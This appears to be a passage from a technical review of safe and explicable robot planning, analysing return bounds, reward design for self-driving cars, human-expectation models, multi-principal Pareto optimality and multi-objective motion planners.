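The rewards and δ together fix the highest tipping probability that the bound allows. Without discounting, a policy that tips the vase with probability *p* and otherwise delivers the napkin is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*. The best return is 10, so the policy is safe if

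10 − 20*p* ≥ 10δ, which means *p* ≤ (1 − δ)/2

At δ = 0.85 the limit is 7.5%, and at δ = 0.80 it is 10%. A robot that fetched one napkin a day and used the whole 10% would tip the vase about 36 times a year.

More generally, if success earns *G* and the accident earns −*L*, the limit is (1 − δ) × *G*/(*G* + *L*). For *G* = 10, it takes these values:

| Reward for tipping the vase | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.85 | δ = 0.80 |
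|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| −90 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| −990 | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.2% |

A designer who reports only δ has not said how much risk the robot may take. "At least 80% of the best return" could mean one accident in ten runs or one in five hundred. Discounting also lowers the return of slow plans, so a fast plan can tip the vase more often than a slow one and still meet the same bound.

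No choice of δ can limit a harm that the model leaves out. At δ = 0.85, the robot drove its base closer to the person. The model has no outcome in which the robot touches her, and represents the move only as an extra step that sometimes fails. The robot followed trajectories that the researchers had generated beforehand with motion-planning software, so any protection against contact had to come from those trajectories.

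### Moving the zero

A percentage of the best return makes sense only if zero has a fixed meaning, and in many reward functions it doesn't. Suppose a designer assigns a reward of 20 to the napkin and 0 to the tipped vase, instead of 10 and −10. The gap between success and accident is still 20, so without discounting the robot ranks its policies by tipping risk as before. But the bound at δ = 0.80 now requires 20(1 − *p*) ≥ 16, so the permitted tipping probability doubles to 20%. With rewards of 100 for the napkin and 80 for the tipped vase, the gap is again 20, but a robot that tips the vase every time satisfies the bound.

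The same problem arises in tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building. Adding a constant *k* to every reward adds *k*/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy in every state, so the best policy stays the same. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best policy is worth 10 and another is worth 8. The second policy keeps 80% of the best value and fails the bound at δ = 0.85. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the values become 20 and 18, and the second policy keeps 90% and passes, even though it has the same effects on the robot and everything around it.

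Subtracting a constant can leave no safe policy, because even the best policy fails the bound wherever its value is negative and δ is below 1. Negative values are common because planners often only minimise costs. Hanni and colleagues avoid this in their cliff worlds by giving the goal a reward of 100 or 1,000.

A fixed allowance, like the slack of Wray and colleagues, would not depend on where zero falls on the return scale. In the patrol example, a bound of "at most 2 below the best return" excludes the same policies whatever constant the designer adds, and it also works for negative values. The designer would still have to decide how many units of return a tipped vase is worth.

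### Choosing δ

Hanni and colleagues leave δ to the designer's experience but suggest estimating it by setting the floor at the lowest return among behaviours known to be safe. In the small cliff world, the best undiscounted return is 94, for walking along the edge. The longest detour, which stays as far from the edge as possible, returns 90. Falling off the cliff returns far less than either, so they propose setting δ to 90/94, or about 0.957, and adjusting it if necessary.

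A bound on return works as a bound on harm if safe behaviour returns much more than unsafe behaviour. Walking off the cliff returns much less than staying safe because the robot is certain to fall, but a path with a small chance of falling may return nearly as much as a safe one. If the edge were slightly slippery, a fall would return roughly 200 less than reaching the goal, so a path along the edge with a 2% chance of falling would return about 90, the same as the safest detour. Any floor low enough to allow the detour would also allow that path.

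The estimate also doesn't match the paper's results for the small cliff world, where detours became possible only at δ = 0.90. A designer who chose 0.957 to allow the longest detour would have ruled out every detour. This is probably because the estimate leaves out discounting, which makes each extra step reduce the return by more, and because the bound also applies from squares close to the goal.

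### A separate cost for harm

Hanni and colleagues state their assumption in a footnote on the first page and again in the discussion of related work, and they name other safety criteria, including worst-case ones, as future work. They add that a designer could replace the robot's reward in the constraint with a cost function. In the 2025 successor to the method, Hanni, Zhang and Montaño acknowledge that tying safety to task performance isn't always feasible, and they give the robot separate cost functions, one with a limit of 0 and another with a limit of 2.5.

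*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on programs that learn policies from rewards, supports separating a bound on return from a bound on harm, because even a penalty of −100 for a collision may not keep a robot from colliding if the expected reward elsewhere is larger.

For the napkin task, a designer could count 1 for a tipped vase and 0 for everything else, and cap the expected total at 0.01. Without discounting, that limits tipping to 1% of runs, regardless of the napkin's value or any constant the designer adds to the rewards. The cap would exclude the plan that moves the vase and allow the one that drives round. It improves on δ, but it limits only an average over runs, as Hanni, Zhang and Montaño say of their own method, so individual runs can still go wrong.

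The designer still has to decide which events count as harm and how much weight to give each one. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) assigns each state a cost of either 0 or 1 and makes the common assumption that unsafe states can be identified from the cost signal or because the run ends. Under such costs, a broken glass and a broken arm count the same. If the designer grades harms by severity instead, a limit such as 2.5 is meaningful only in the units the designer chose. With a limit of zero, the designer does not need to grade harms but must still choose which events count.

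*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, finds that safety standards such as ISO 26262 don't define safety in a form that a designer could turn into a reward or objective. Some researchers grade collisions by the car's speed at impact. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't account for who or what the car hits.

### Mispriced crashes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well researchers make these choices. They reviewed 19 publications in which self-driving cars learn from rewards and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the drive that ends in a crash higher than staying parked.

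For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how much crash risk the reward function would accept before it favoured staying parked. If *p* is the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point is where

value of staying parked = *p* × value of arriving + (1 − *p*) × value of crashing

Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would still be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

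The same test works for the napkin. A robot that does nothing earns 0, so the break-even point is 0 = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.5. Trying to deliver the napkin therefore has a higher expected reward than doing nothing whenever the vase survives more than half the time. The bound at δ = 0.80 lowers the permitted chance of tipping the vase from 50% to 10%, so it does add protection, but it starts from a level of risk that few people with a vase of water on the table would accept.

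A low crash penalty can help early in training, because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too high. Knox and colleagues argue that the designer need not keep the penalty low, and can raise it to its true value as the car improves. The argument for a low penalty does not apply to a planner that already has its model, like that of Hanni and colleagues.

Part of the problem is that researchers design rewards by trial and error. Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed theirs, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. This can overfit a reward to the situations the researchers happened to test. Many also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving instead of the outcomes themselves. For example, one reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from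 moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. If a designer made lane changes a separate safety cost and capped them, the car could provably meet the cap and still be wrong to stay in its lane near that pedestrian.

These were research systems, and most of the rewards combined safety and progress in a single sum, so the failure rate for separate costs may be lower. But Knox and colleagues note that designing a reward function is equivalent to designing a cost function, and an omitted event is just as hard to notice in a separate cost. The choice of terms can also change how often agents collide. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), driving agents collided on 42.5% of runs with one version of a reward function and on 35.5% with another, at the same traffic density.

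A robot that learns its costs from data can miss an event that its designer anticipated. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of 0. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The unsafe event never occurred in the data, so the learned model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the robot picks the unsafe one. After each violation the learning method raises the penalty per unit of predicted cost, but the predicted cost is zero, so the total penalty stays at zero and the robot repeats its choice. The paper's safety theorem does not wrongly certify the zero limit here, because it subtracts a margin for errors in the cost model. However, calculating that margin requires knowing about the cost that the model missed.

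## Planning with the human's model as well as the robot's

The planner can check a limit on harm in the robot's model alone, because the limit concerns what the robot will actually do. People's expectations of the robot depend on the human's model. In Safe Explicable Planning, the two models may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards, which rules out the usual linear program. If only the rewards differed, the planner could score the same runs with each model's rewards.

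### One policy, two lists of frequencies

Suppose a carpenter has repaired the sticking door, so pushing it now always gets the cart to the workbench. A human watching believes the door is locked, so in the human's model a push leaves the cart where it was. The cart's policy is to push once and go around if the door stays shut.

In the robot's model the first push works, so the discounted frequencies at the door are 1 for pushing and 0 for going round. In the human's model the push fails and the detour starts one step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the frequencies are 1 and 0.9. With a single model, some memoryless policy always matches the frequencies of a policy that uses memory. Here no memoryless policy matches both sets of frequencies, because the robot's require a cart that always pushes, while the human's require one that goes round with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 47%,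 whenever it is at the door.

The linear program for a single model runs into the same problem. A planner could use one set of unknowns *x*(*s*, *a*) for the robot's model and another set *y*(*s*, *a*) for the human's, each with its own flow equations. But both sets have to come from the same policy, which requires

*x*(*s*, *a*) × Σ_b *y*(*s*, *b*) = *y*(*s*, *a*) × Σ_b *x*(*s*, *b*)

for every state and action. This multiplies unknowns together, so the program is no longer linear. The permitted region is generally not convex either, and a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* gives the two transition models as the reason why existing methods for constrained MDPs don't apply directly, and Hanni and colleagues search through whole policies instead.

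Planning with both models is harder when actions have chance outcomes. For problems where every action has a certain outcome, *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) uses two copies of every fact, one for the robot and one for what the human believes. An optimal plan for this enlarged problem is the most explicable plan. This works because a fixed sequence of actions leads to exactly one state in each model, so the planner can track both. A policy that reacts to chance events may take different actions in the two models, so there is no single sequence to track.

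### Whether people expect what would score best

Hanni and colleagues assume that the planner has the human's model, and that people expect the robot to do whatever scores best in that model. The first assumption is a strong one. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) call the human's model "inherently hidden" and warn that it can differ arbitrarily from the robot's. For example, a robot that has to darken a room but can't easily move around may find it easiest to break the light bulbs, while people who don't know it has trouble moving would expect it to use the switch or the blinds.

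People may also have different models of the robot. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) reports a questionnaire in which 16 of 20 people agreed that a self-driving car should always stay in the centre of its lane unless it is changing lanes, and four disagreed, so any single model would be wrong about some of them.

The second premise has a problem even if the planner knows the person's beliefs exactly. A policy's value in the human's model measures how good the policy looks to her, not how likely she thinks the robot is to follow it. Suppose she believes that the corridor by the windows is worth 10 and the one by the kitchen 9.9, so she expects the robot to go by the windows. A robot that always goes past the kitchen surprises her every time, even though it keeps 99% of the best value in her model.

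A common weaker assumption is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they give better runs a higher probability but don't rule out worse ones. In the standard form, the odds between two runs are *e* raised to the difference in their returns. The odds on the windows are then *e*^0.1, or about 1.1 to 1. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, the odds become *e*^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The best policy is the same at any scale, so someone has to estimate the right scale from data about people.

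A robot can also behave as people expect and still leave them unsure what it will do next. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls a plan explicable if it is one of the plans the person expects, and predictable if its first steps leave few possible ways to continue. When a robot approaches a junction, people may find either of two actions sensible, but someone standing there probably cares more about which one the robot will take than about whether it is sensible.

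The safety bound holds even if the planner's estimate of the human's model is wrong, because the planner checks the bound in the robot's model. But the robot could then give up return to behave in a way that nobody expected. At δ = 0.85, the bound lets it lose up to 15% of its best return.

### What the studies with people measured

Zhang and colleagues do without the human's hidden model by learning from examples. People label each action in a plan with the task it seems to serve, or leave the label empty if the action makes no sense to them. A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, learns to predict these labels. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label.

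The researchers tested this on a robot that built towers from heavy and light blocks. The blocks looked alike to people, but the robot could tell them apart by their markers, and its planner penalized lifting heavy ones more. Its optimal plan could therefore include extra moves that seemed pointless. The researchers trained the model on labelled plans for 23 problems, which they expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. Thirteen people then watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems. They labelled 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the optimal plans. On a ten-point scale of comprehensibility, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 on average and the optimal plans 6.92. Both differences were significant at *p* < 0.001.

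In all eight problems, the lowest-cost plan was likely to look strange, so the average benefit in ordinary use would be smaller. In 19 of the 23 training problems, the lowest-cost plan was also the most explicable. The study is good evidence that a planner can learn from examples what people find sensible. Its method doesn't assume that people expect the best plan under some set of beliefs, so the results aren't evidence for that premise.

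In a separate simulation of a rover, plans chosen for predictability were modestly longer than ordinary ones, by between 0.4% and 12% across six sets of problems and about 6.5% on average. But the learned model was less accurate, and its estimates of explicability and predictability generally fell between 50% and 150% of the true values.

In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang asked people more directly about their beliefs. In their driving simulation, a self-driving car follows another car that suddenly slows down on a sleety road. Braking works badly on sleet, so the most efficient response is to steer into the next lane. The researchers recruited 15 people online and excluded one who failed an attention check. Of the other 14, 12 expected braking to slow the car effectively on sleet.

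Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate what comes to mind easily, since most people mainly drive in ordinary conditions. But the participants had also just watched the car brake on an ordinary road, which may have influenced their answers.

The researchers then trained three drivers. One maximised a reward built from the participants' ratings of what matters in driving, and it steered away at once. One learned only from the participants' answers about which clips they expected more, and it braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The third combined both sources, and it braked first and then steered. A new group of people, told about the sleet, rated all three out of ten. Gong and Zhang also report each driver's return under the first driver's reward:

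| Driver | Average rating | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Steers at once | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| Brakes and stays in lane | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Brakes, then steers | 7.6 | 11.0 |

The combined driver lost about 8% of the return and got the highest rating. But only 11 people gave valid ratings, and the evidence is weaker than the reported *p* = 0.037 suggests, because the test treats the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 people. The test also doesn't show which drivers differ. With standard deviations of more than two points, the lead over the driver that only brakes could easily be due to chance.

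The ratings also measure which driver people preferred, which may not be the one they expected. The driver that learned only from expectations came second, though it should have come first if people simply like what they expect. Perhaps people also wanted the car to keep its distance, or perhaps the driver had learned their expectations badly.

The study supports the idea that people can be wrong about how a machine will move, but it doesn't show that they work out the best policy from their mistaken beliefs. Someone who, out of habit, expects a car to brake would give much the same answers. Gong and Zhang state that they assume people are noisily rational and don't easily change their mistaken beliefs as they watch. The second assumption is plausible for a deep-seated bias, but less so for the locked door, where one successful push would correct the mistake.

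### Serving two people who disagree

A policy can also be Pareto-optimal when each objective is evaluated under different beliefs about the world. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study a robot that acts for two or more people, its principals, who want different things and make different predictions. Each objective is one principal's expected utility, calculated from that principal's own beliefs.

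In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet before they see the cake.

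A robot that weighs Alice's and Bob's utilities with fixed weights after it sees the cake can't carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). Bob gets the cake if *r* is below 1/3, Alice gets it if *r* is above 2/3, and they share it in between. The cake's colour doesn't affect these scores. Even when *r* is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, at least one person expects no more than 20.

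The theorem says how the weights have to change. At each step, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action, or the lottery over actions, that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(observations | actions) × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂(observations | actions) × E₂

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability that Alice's prior beliefs assign to the robot's observations so far, given its actions. E₁ is the utility Alice would now expect from the choice if the robot follows its policy afterwards. P₂ and E₂ are the corresponding quantities for Bob.

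If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving the cake to Alice scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5, so the robot gives it to Alice. If each had been only 60% sure of their colour, the ratio would have been 1.5 and the robot would have split the cake, because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them.

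The proof turns the two sets of beliefs into one planning problem. If the robot can choose between policies at random at the start, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected utilities. In the combined problem, a hidden coin lands heads with probability *w*₁. After heads, the world follows Alice's beliefs and the robot earns her utility. After tails, Bob's beliefs and utility apply instead. A policy's expected utility is then exactly the weighted sum. An optimal robot would use its observations to infer how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the observations under that person's beliefs.

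The weight therefore moves towards whoever predicted better, although nobody chose to reward good predictions. Alice gives up cake in the case she thinks unlikely in return for more in the case she thinks likely, and Bob does the reverse. The effect compounds, so after three independent observations like the colour, all in Alice's favour, her weight is 729 times Bob's. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights stay fixed. The result then reduces to an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

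One detail of the theorem needs repair because Critch and Russell allow a starting weight of zero, which guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, as in other weighted sums. An earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), defines Pareto optimality in the weak sense, so zero weights cause no problem there.

The theorem also requires that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This matters because the bet is better than splitting only according to their own beliefs. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average from the bet, so splitting dominates it. A policy can therefore be Pareto-optimal under the principals' beliefs but dominated under the true probabilities.

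### A policy with memory at the repaired door

The robot in Critch and Russell's theorem needs memory, because its weights depend on everything it has observed. Hanni and colleagues compare only policies that fix one action per state. This suggests that a policy with memory could dominate members of their Pareto set, but neither paper draws this inference, and the theorem doesn't prove it, because the settings differ. Critch and Russell treat both sets of beliefs alike, with each principal's expected utility as an objective. Hanni and colleagues take the robot's model as true and use it only for the safety bound.

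The repaired door example shows that it can happen in their setting too. As before, the bench is worth 10 and the detour delays the reward by one step. Let δ be 0.99.

| Policy at the door | Robot's model | Human's model | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Always go round | 9 | 9 | No |
| Push once, then go round | 10 | 8.1 | Yes |

"Always push" is the only safe policy that fixes one action at the door, so it is the whole Pareto set for policies of that kind. The policy with memory is just as good in the robot's model and much better in the human's. The two are equally good when starting from halfway round the detour, so the policy with memory dominates "always push". Randomising without memory helps less, because the safety bound lets the cart go round with probability 0.1 at most, which is worth about 4.7 in the human's model.

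But if the robot's model is true, the door opens at the first push, so the two safe policies look the same to anyone watching. The policy with memory does better only when the door is locked, which never happens. As with the cake, the outcome meets the person's goals in the case she expects and the robot's in the case that occurs. The difference would matter if the robot announced its plan, since "I'll try the door, and go round if it's locked" sounds sensible to someone who thinks it is locked. It would also matter if she turned out to be right, because the cart without memory would keep pushing forever.

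### Learning a reward for expected behaviour

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* returns to a single model by changing what the robot maximises. It builds on the work of Gong and Zhang, who show people pairs of clips, ask which is more expected, and fit a "surrogate" reward *u* to the answers, rather than learning the person's beliefs and rewards separately. The total of *u* over a run is meant to equal the logarithm of the probability the person would give to that run. As printed, *u* depends only on the state and action, but that probability also depends on the next state. The two therefore match exactly only in special cases, unless *u* may also depend on the next state.

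With *u* in place of the human's model, the planning problem becomes:

maximise the expected total of *u*

subject to expected return ≥ *d*₀, and expected total of each cost *i* ≤ *dᵢ*

All these expectations use the true transition probabilities, so each policy has one list of frequencies again and the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP. At the repaired door, "always push" and "push once, then go round" now score the same because they produce the same runs.

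*Safe Explicable Policy Search* also simplifies the objective it replaces. Gong and Zhang score a policy by how closely its distribution of runs matches the distribution the person expects. If she expects the robot to go left 60% of the time and right 40%, a robot scored on her expectations alone does best by matching those frequencies. The new objective drops the terms that reward randomness, so the robot would always go left. This seems reasonable for a robot near people, but its behavior no longer matches the distribution they expect.

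The method represents the policy as a neural network and improves it with constrained policy optimisation. Each update replaces the objective and the limits with linear approximations near the current policy, then takes the best step that changes the policy only a little. If the current policy breaks a limit, the update ignores the objective and takes a step that reduces the violation. The original algorithm has a formula for the update with one limit, and *Safe Explicable Policy Search* derives a formula for two limits. A general-purpose solver could not produce solutions in a reasonable time.

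In the first of two simulated tasks, the robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user doesn't know about the hazards but thinks some boxes on the way are fragile. Over eight training runs per method, the researchers compared their method with three others, which maximised the robot's own reward, *u*, and a weighted sum of the two. The new method reached the goal and avoided both the boxes and the hazards. The other three broke the safety limit, as expected, because they weren't constrained by it.

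The second task is a fairer test of the separate floor on return. The robot has to avoid moving obstacles on its way to a goal, and the user expects it to press two buttons first. The researchers set *d*₀ = 0 and the cost limit at 2.5. The robot pressed both buttons and earned a low return without the floor, but pressed only the nearer button with it. A version that added the return to the objective instead of using a floor also pressed one button but wandered on the way.

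The researchers also had a UR5 robot arm pass cups to a person at a table, with a glass in the way. When the arm maximised its own reward, it put the cup down next to the glass. When it maximised only how well it met the person's expectations, it knocked over the plastic bottle that stood in for the glass. With the new method, it gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup near the person. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or the chance of a spill, and pushing a full glass carries some risk.

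None of these experiments tested what real people expected. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* assumes that *u* is given and leaves a study with human subjects to future work. The planner no longer needs the human's model, but it needs a reward that captures the same expectations. The evidence that such a reward can be learned well comes from the small driving study.

The guarantees are weaker than those of Safe Explicable Planning. An exact optimum of the new problem would be at least weakly Pareto-optimal on *u*, return and costs. But constrained policy optimisation improves a neural network in small steps and may settle on a policy that is only better than similar ones, so the method offers no proof of Pareto optimality. The two-limit formula solves the simplified problem exactly, but the resulting policy can still break a limit because of the simplification. The method therefore includes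 a step that reduces violations, and the claim that the robot stays safe while it learns holds only approximately.

Even when the limits hold, they apply only to averages over runs and starting states, whereas the bound set by δ applies from every state. There may also be no policy that meets both a floor on return and a separate limit on harm. The designer then has to relax one, and the paper suggests relaxing the floor on return, though it acknowledges that this is difficult.

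## Continuous motion and imperfect sensing

Most of the proofs so far concern a robot that moves among a finite set of states and always knows which one it is in. A real cart moves through continuous space and estimates where people and walls are from imperfect camera data. Planners with guarantees exist for continuous motion and for imperfect sensing, but the guarantees are weaker, and most cover only one of the two.

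### Several ways to reach each place

Sampling-based planners don't need a fixed list of states. The best-known design, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), starts from the robot's current state. It picks a random point in the space, finds the nearest node of the tree and tries a motion from there. If the motion hits nothing, its end becomes a new node, and the tree grows until a branch reaches the goal. A fast-moving cart can't stop or turn instantly, so each motion also has to obey the equations for how the cart's position, heading and speed change under each command. Researchers call this kinodynamic planning.

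Stable Sparse RRT, a kinodynamic planner for a single cost, covers the space with small neighbourhoods and keeps only the lowest-cost node in each. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf et al., 2026) extends it to several costs by keeping every node that no other node in the neighbourhood dominates.

One test shows why keeping a single node isn't enough. A simulated robot has to go through a narrow gap by the shortest path that stays within a limit on a second cost, which is high in one area. The shortest route to the gap crosses that area and uses up most of the limit, so a planner that keeps only that route can't finish within the limit. Stable Sparse RRT found a valid path in 11% of 100 runs, and the version that keeps sets found one in every run. The carts from depots A and B had the same problem at the junction.

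The thesis *PO-RRT** also keeps a set at each node, with path length and probability of failure as the objectives. Survival probabilities multiply along a path, so the planner adds their logarithms. Two stretches with failure probabilities of 2% and 3% give a survival probability of 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95.1%.

That sum is correct only if failures on different stretches are independent. Suppose a cart's path runs through all ten bays along an aisle, and a pallet is equally likely to be in any one of them. Each bay has a 10% chance of being blocked, so the sum gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the cart is certain to hit the pallet. If instead there is a 10% chance that one long load blocks all ten bays, the sum still gives 65%, but the true probability is 10%.

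### Near-optimal in the limit

A planner that samples at random will almost never find the exact best path, so its guarantee has to be about paths close to that path. Razzaq and colleagues measure closeness by a distance *r*. (They write it as δ, which is unrelated to the δ in Safe Explicable Planning.) Two paths are similar if a robot on one can stay within *r* of a robot on the other by adjusting its timing. A path is robust if it stays more than *r* away from every obstacle and the robot still has a similar path available when its start and end points shift by *r*.

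A planner is asymptotically near-Pareto-optimal if, with probability 1, the set it returns eventually contains a close match for the costs of every robust Pareto-optimal path. The allowed error must shrink to zero as *r* and the planner's other tolerances do. For their own planner, Razzaq and colleagues derive this bound on each cost *i* of the match π for a path π*:

*cᵢ*(π) ≤ (1 + (*r* *Kᵢ* + *εᵢ*) / Δ*ᵢ*) × *cᵢ*(π*)

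*Kᵢ* is a Lipschitz constant, so cost *i* differs between two paths from the same start by at most *Kᵢ* times the greatest distance between them. The planner may discard one of two nodes in a neighbourhood as a duplicate if they differ by less than *εᵢ* on every cost. The proof cuts π* into short segments, and Δ*ᵢ* is the least that any segment adds to cost *i*. On each segment, the match can add *r* *Kᵢ* more to cost *i* than π* does because it runs beside π*, and another *εᵢ* because the planner may have discarded a slightly better node. There are at most *cᵢ*(π*)/Δ*ᵢ* segments, which gives the bound. If the extra cost is 0.1 metres per segment and every segment is at least 0.5 metres long, the match may be up to 20% longer than π*.

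The Lipschitz condition allows one node to represent its neighbours. A fixed penalty for crossing a painted line, or a penalty of 1 for a collision, violates the condition because two paths a millimetre apart can differ by the whole penalty. The dynamics need a similar condition, so that a small change in state or command has only a proportionate effect on the motion.

The theorem requires costs to add up along the path, but this condition fails in some of the experiments. One cost is 100 minus the path's smallest distance from an obstacle. If the two halves of a path come within 9 and 12 units of an obstacle, they cost 91 and 88, but the whole path costs 91 rather than their sum, 179. A similar theorem may well hold for this cost, since moving a path slightly changes its smallest distance from an obstacle only slightly, but the printed proof doesn't cover it.

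Razzaq and colleagues also use the weak form of Pareto optimality, in which a path is dominated only if another is strictly better on every cost. Many paths tie for the best clearance, and all of them are Pareto-optimal under this definition, however long they are.

### When the computing time runs out

"Asymptotic" describes what happens as the number of iterations grows without limit. The theorem doesn't give a number of iterations after which the set is good enough, or even after which the planner has probably found a path. If a user stops the planner after ten seconds, the paths it has found are free of collisions in its map and none dominates another, but a much better path may still be missing.

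The proof requires only that each iteration have a positive chance of making progress. That chance can be tiny, and it falls as the guarantee gets tighter. In a state space with two position and two velocity dimensions, halving *r* cuts a neighbourhood's volume to a sixteenth, so random samples land in it far less often.

A large *r* also has a drawback, because the guarantee doesn't cover paths that aren't robust. A cart 60 centimetres wide has at most 5 centimetres to spare on each side of a 70-centimetre doorway. If *r* is 10 centimetres, the planner may send the cart the long way round, no matter how long the planner runs.

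The experiments suggest that the planner is useful well before it converges to the true Pareto front. In a simple map, one minute of computing gave about 50 undominated paths on average, and these covered roughly 80% of the area that the true front would cover. In a map with a non-convex front, a single 30-second run found paths through all three kinds of route, while weighted sums with 101 different weights, at 30 seconds each, found only the two extremes. All of these experiments were simulations with fixed, known obstacles.

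The version of the planner for constrained problems can return a path that exceeds the safety limit. It keeps nodes that exceed the limit by up to a set buffer, since otherwise it might discard the near-copies of the best path that its proof relies on. With the 20% error above, a limit of 5 gets a buffer of 1, so the returned path may reach 6. This could easily happen, because the planner returns the shortest path it has kept, and breaking a limit often makes a path shorter. Setting the limit at about 4.17 would bring the limit plus buffer to 5, but it would also exclude some permitted paths.

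Ranking safety strictly above speed is also harder with continuous costs. If costs are whole numbers with a known maximum, a large enough weight on the first cost reproduces a strict ranking. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no single score can do this for continuous costs. The score would need a separate interval for each value of the first cost, to rank values of the second within it. The intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions. In practice, two sampled paths rarely tie exactly on the first cost, so the second would rarely affect which path is chosen. Their planner therefore allows a tolerance, much like slack. With two costs the resulting error is bounded, but with three or more the path can be arbitrarily bad on the third.

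### Several robots at a crossing

*Pareto optimal multi-robot motion planning* (Zhao and Zhu, 2018) treats each robot's arrival time as a separate objective and requires the robots to keep a minimum distance from one another. It uses full rather than weak Pareto optimality, but a policy can still meet this standard by getting one robot through quickly while another waits for a long time.

The planner works on a series of increasingly fine grids. Zhao and Zhu prove that the computed trade-offs between arrival times converge to the true ones, and this convergence doesn't depend on chance. The planner outputs a policy for every joint position on the grid, whereas the random tree gives separate paths from one starting point. But the theorem again covers only the limit and doesn't bound the error on a particular grid.

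In a test with three small wheeled robots at a model crossroads, a policy computed in 1.05 seconds got all three across without a collision. Two of them slowed down to let the third go first. Finer grids greatly increased the computation time, which for two robots rose from about 2 seconds on a grid of 145 points to about six hours on one of 416,689.

When several moves were Pareto-optimal, the robots in this test picked one at random. Over several steps, this can produce a run that isn't Pareto-optimal. Suppose the Pareto-optimal pairs of arrival times are (5, 8) and (8, 5) seconds, and the robots take a one-second step towards the first. From their new positions, the Pareto-optimal pairs might be (4, 7) and (9, 4.5). If they now pick the second, they arrive after 10 and 5.5 seconds in total, which is worse for both than (8, 5). The robots could avoid this by storing the trade-off they chose,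 as in the method of Ohlmann and colleagues.

### What a grid has to preserve

A proof about a grid holds for physical motion if three conditions are met. The grid model must include everywhere the robot might end up after each action, from any point in its starting cell. The motion itself must be safe, because the robot can clip a corner while travelling between two safe points. Costs on the grid must be close to the physical costs, within a known margin. Grouping grid cells into larger clusters makes each condition harder to meet.

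Zhao and Zhu deal with rounding by letting a robot move to any grid point near where its motion would really end. For their wheeled robots, whose speed and heading don't depend on position, "near" means within twice the grid spacing. With 5-centimetre spacing and one-second time steps, a cart can be off by 10 centimetres after one step and 2 metres after 20. Halving both the spacing and the time step leaves the total error over those 20 seconds at 2 metres, because each error is half as large but there are twice as many. The theorem therefore requires the spacing to shrink faster than the time step.

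In effect, the planner optimistically lets the robot choose the rounding. It also allows joint positions up to one grid spacing outside the safe region, so two robots can be closer than the required separation by up to 1.4 spacings. On the coarsest grid for two robots, the spacing was half the required separation, which was only just enough to keep the robots from touching, so the theorem's version would have let them overlap. The researchers sensibly left this enlargement of the safe region out of their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the programs they ran.

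A planner can instead treat the rounding as an opponent's choice, as in the games of Watanabe and colleagues. Any strategy that wins against every possible rounding then works for the real robot, however coarse the grid, provided the motions between grid points are also safe. But there may be no winning strategy on a coarse grid.

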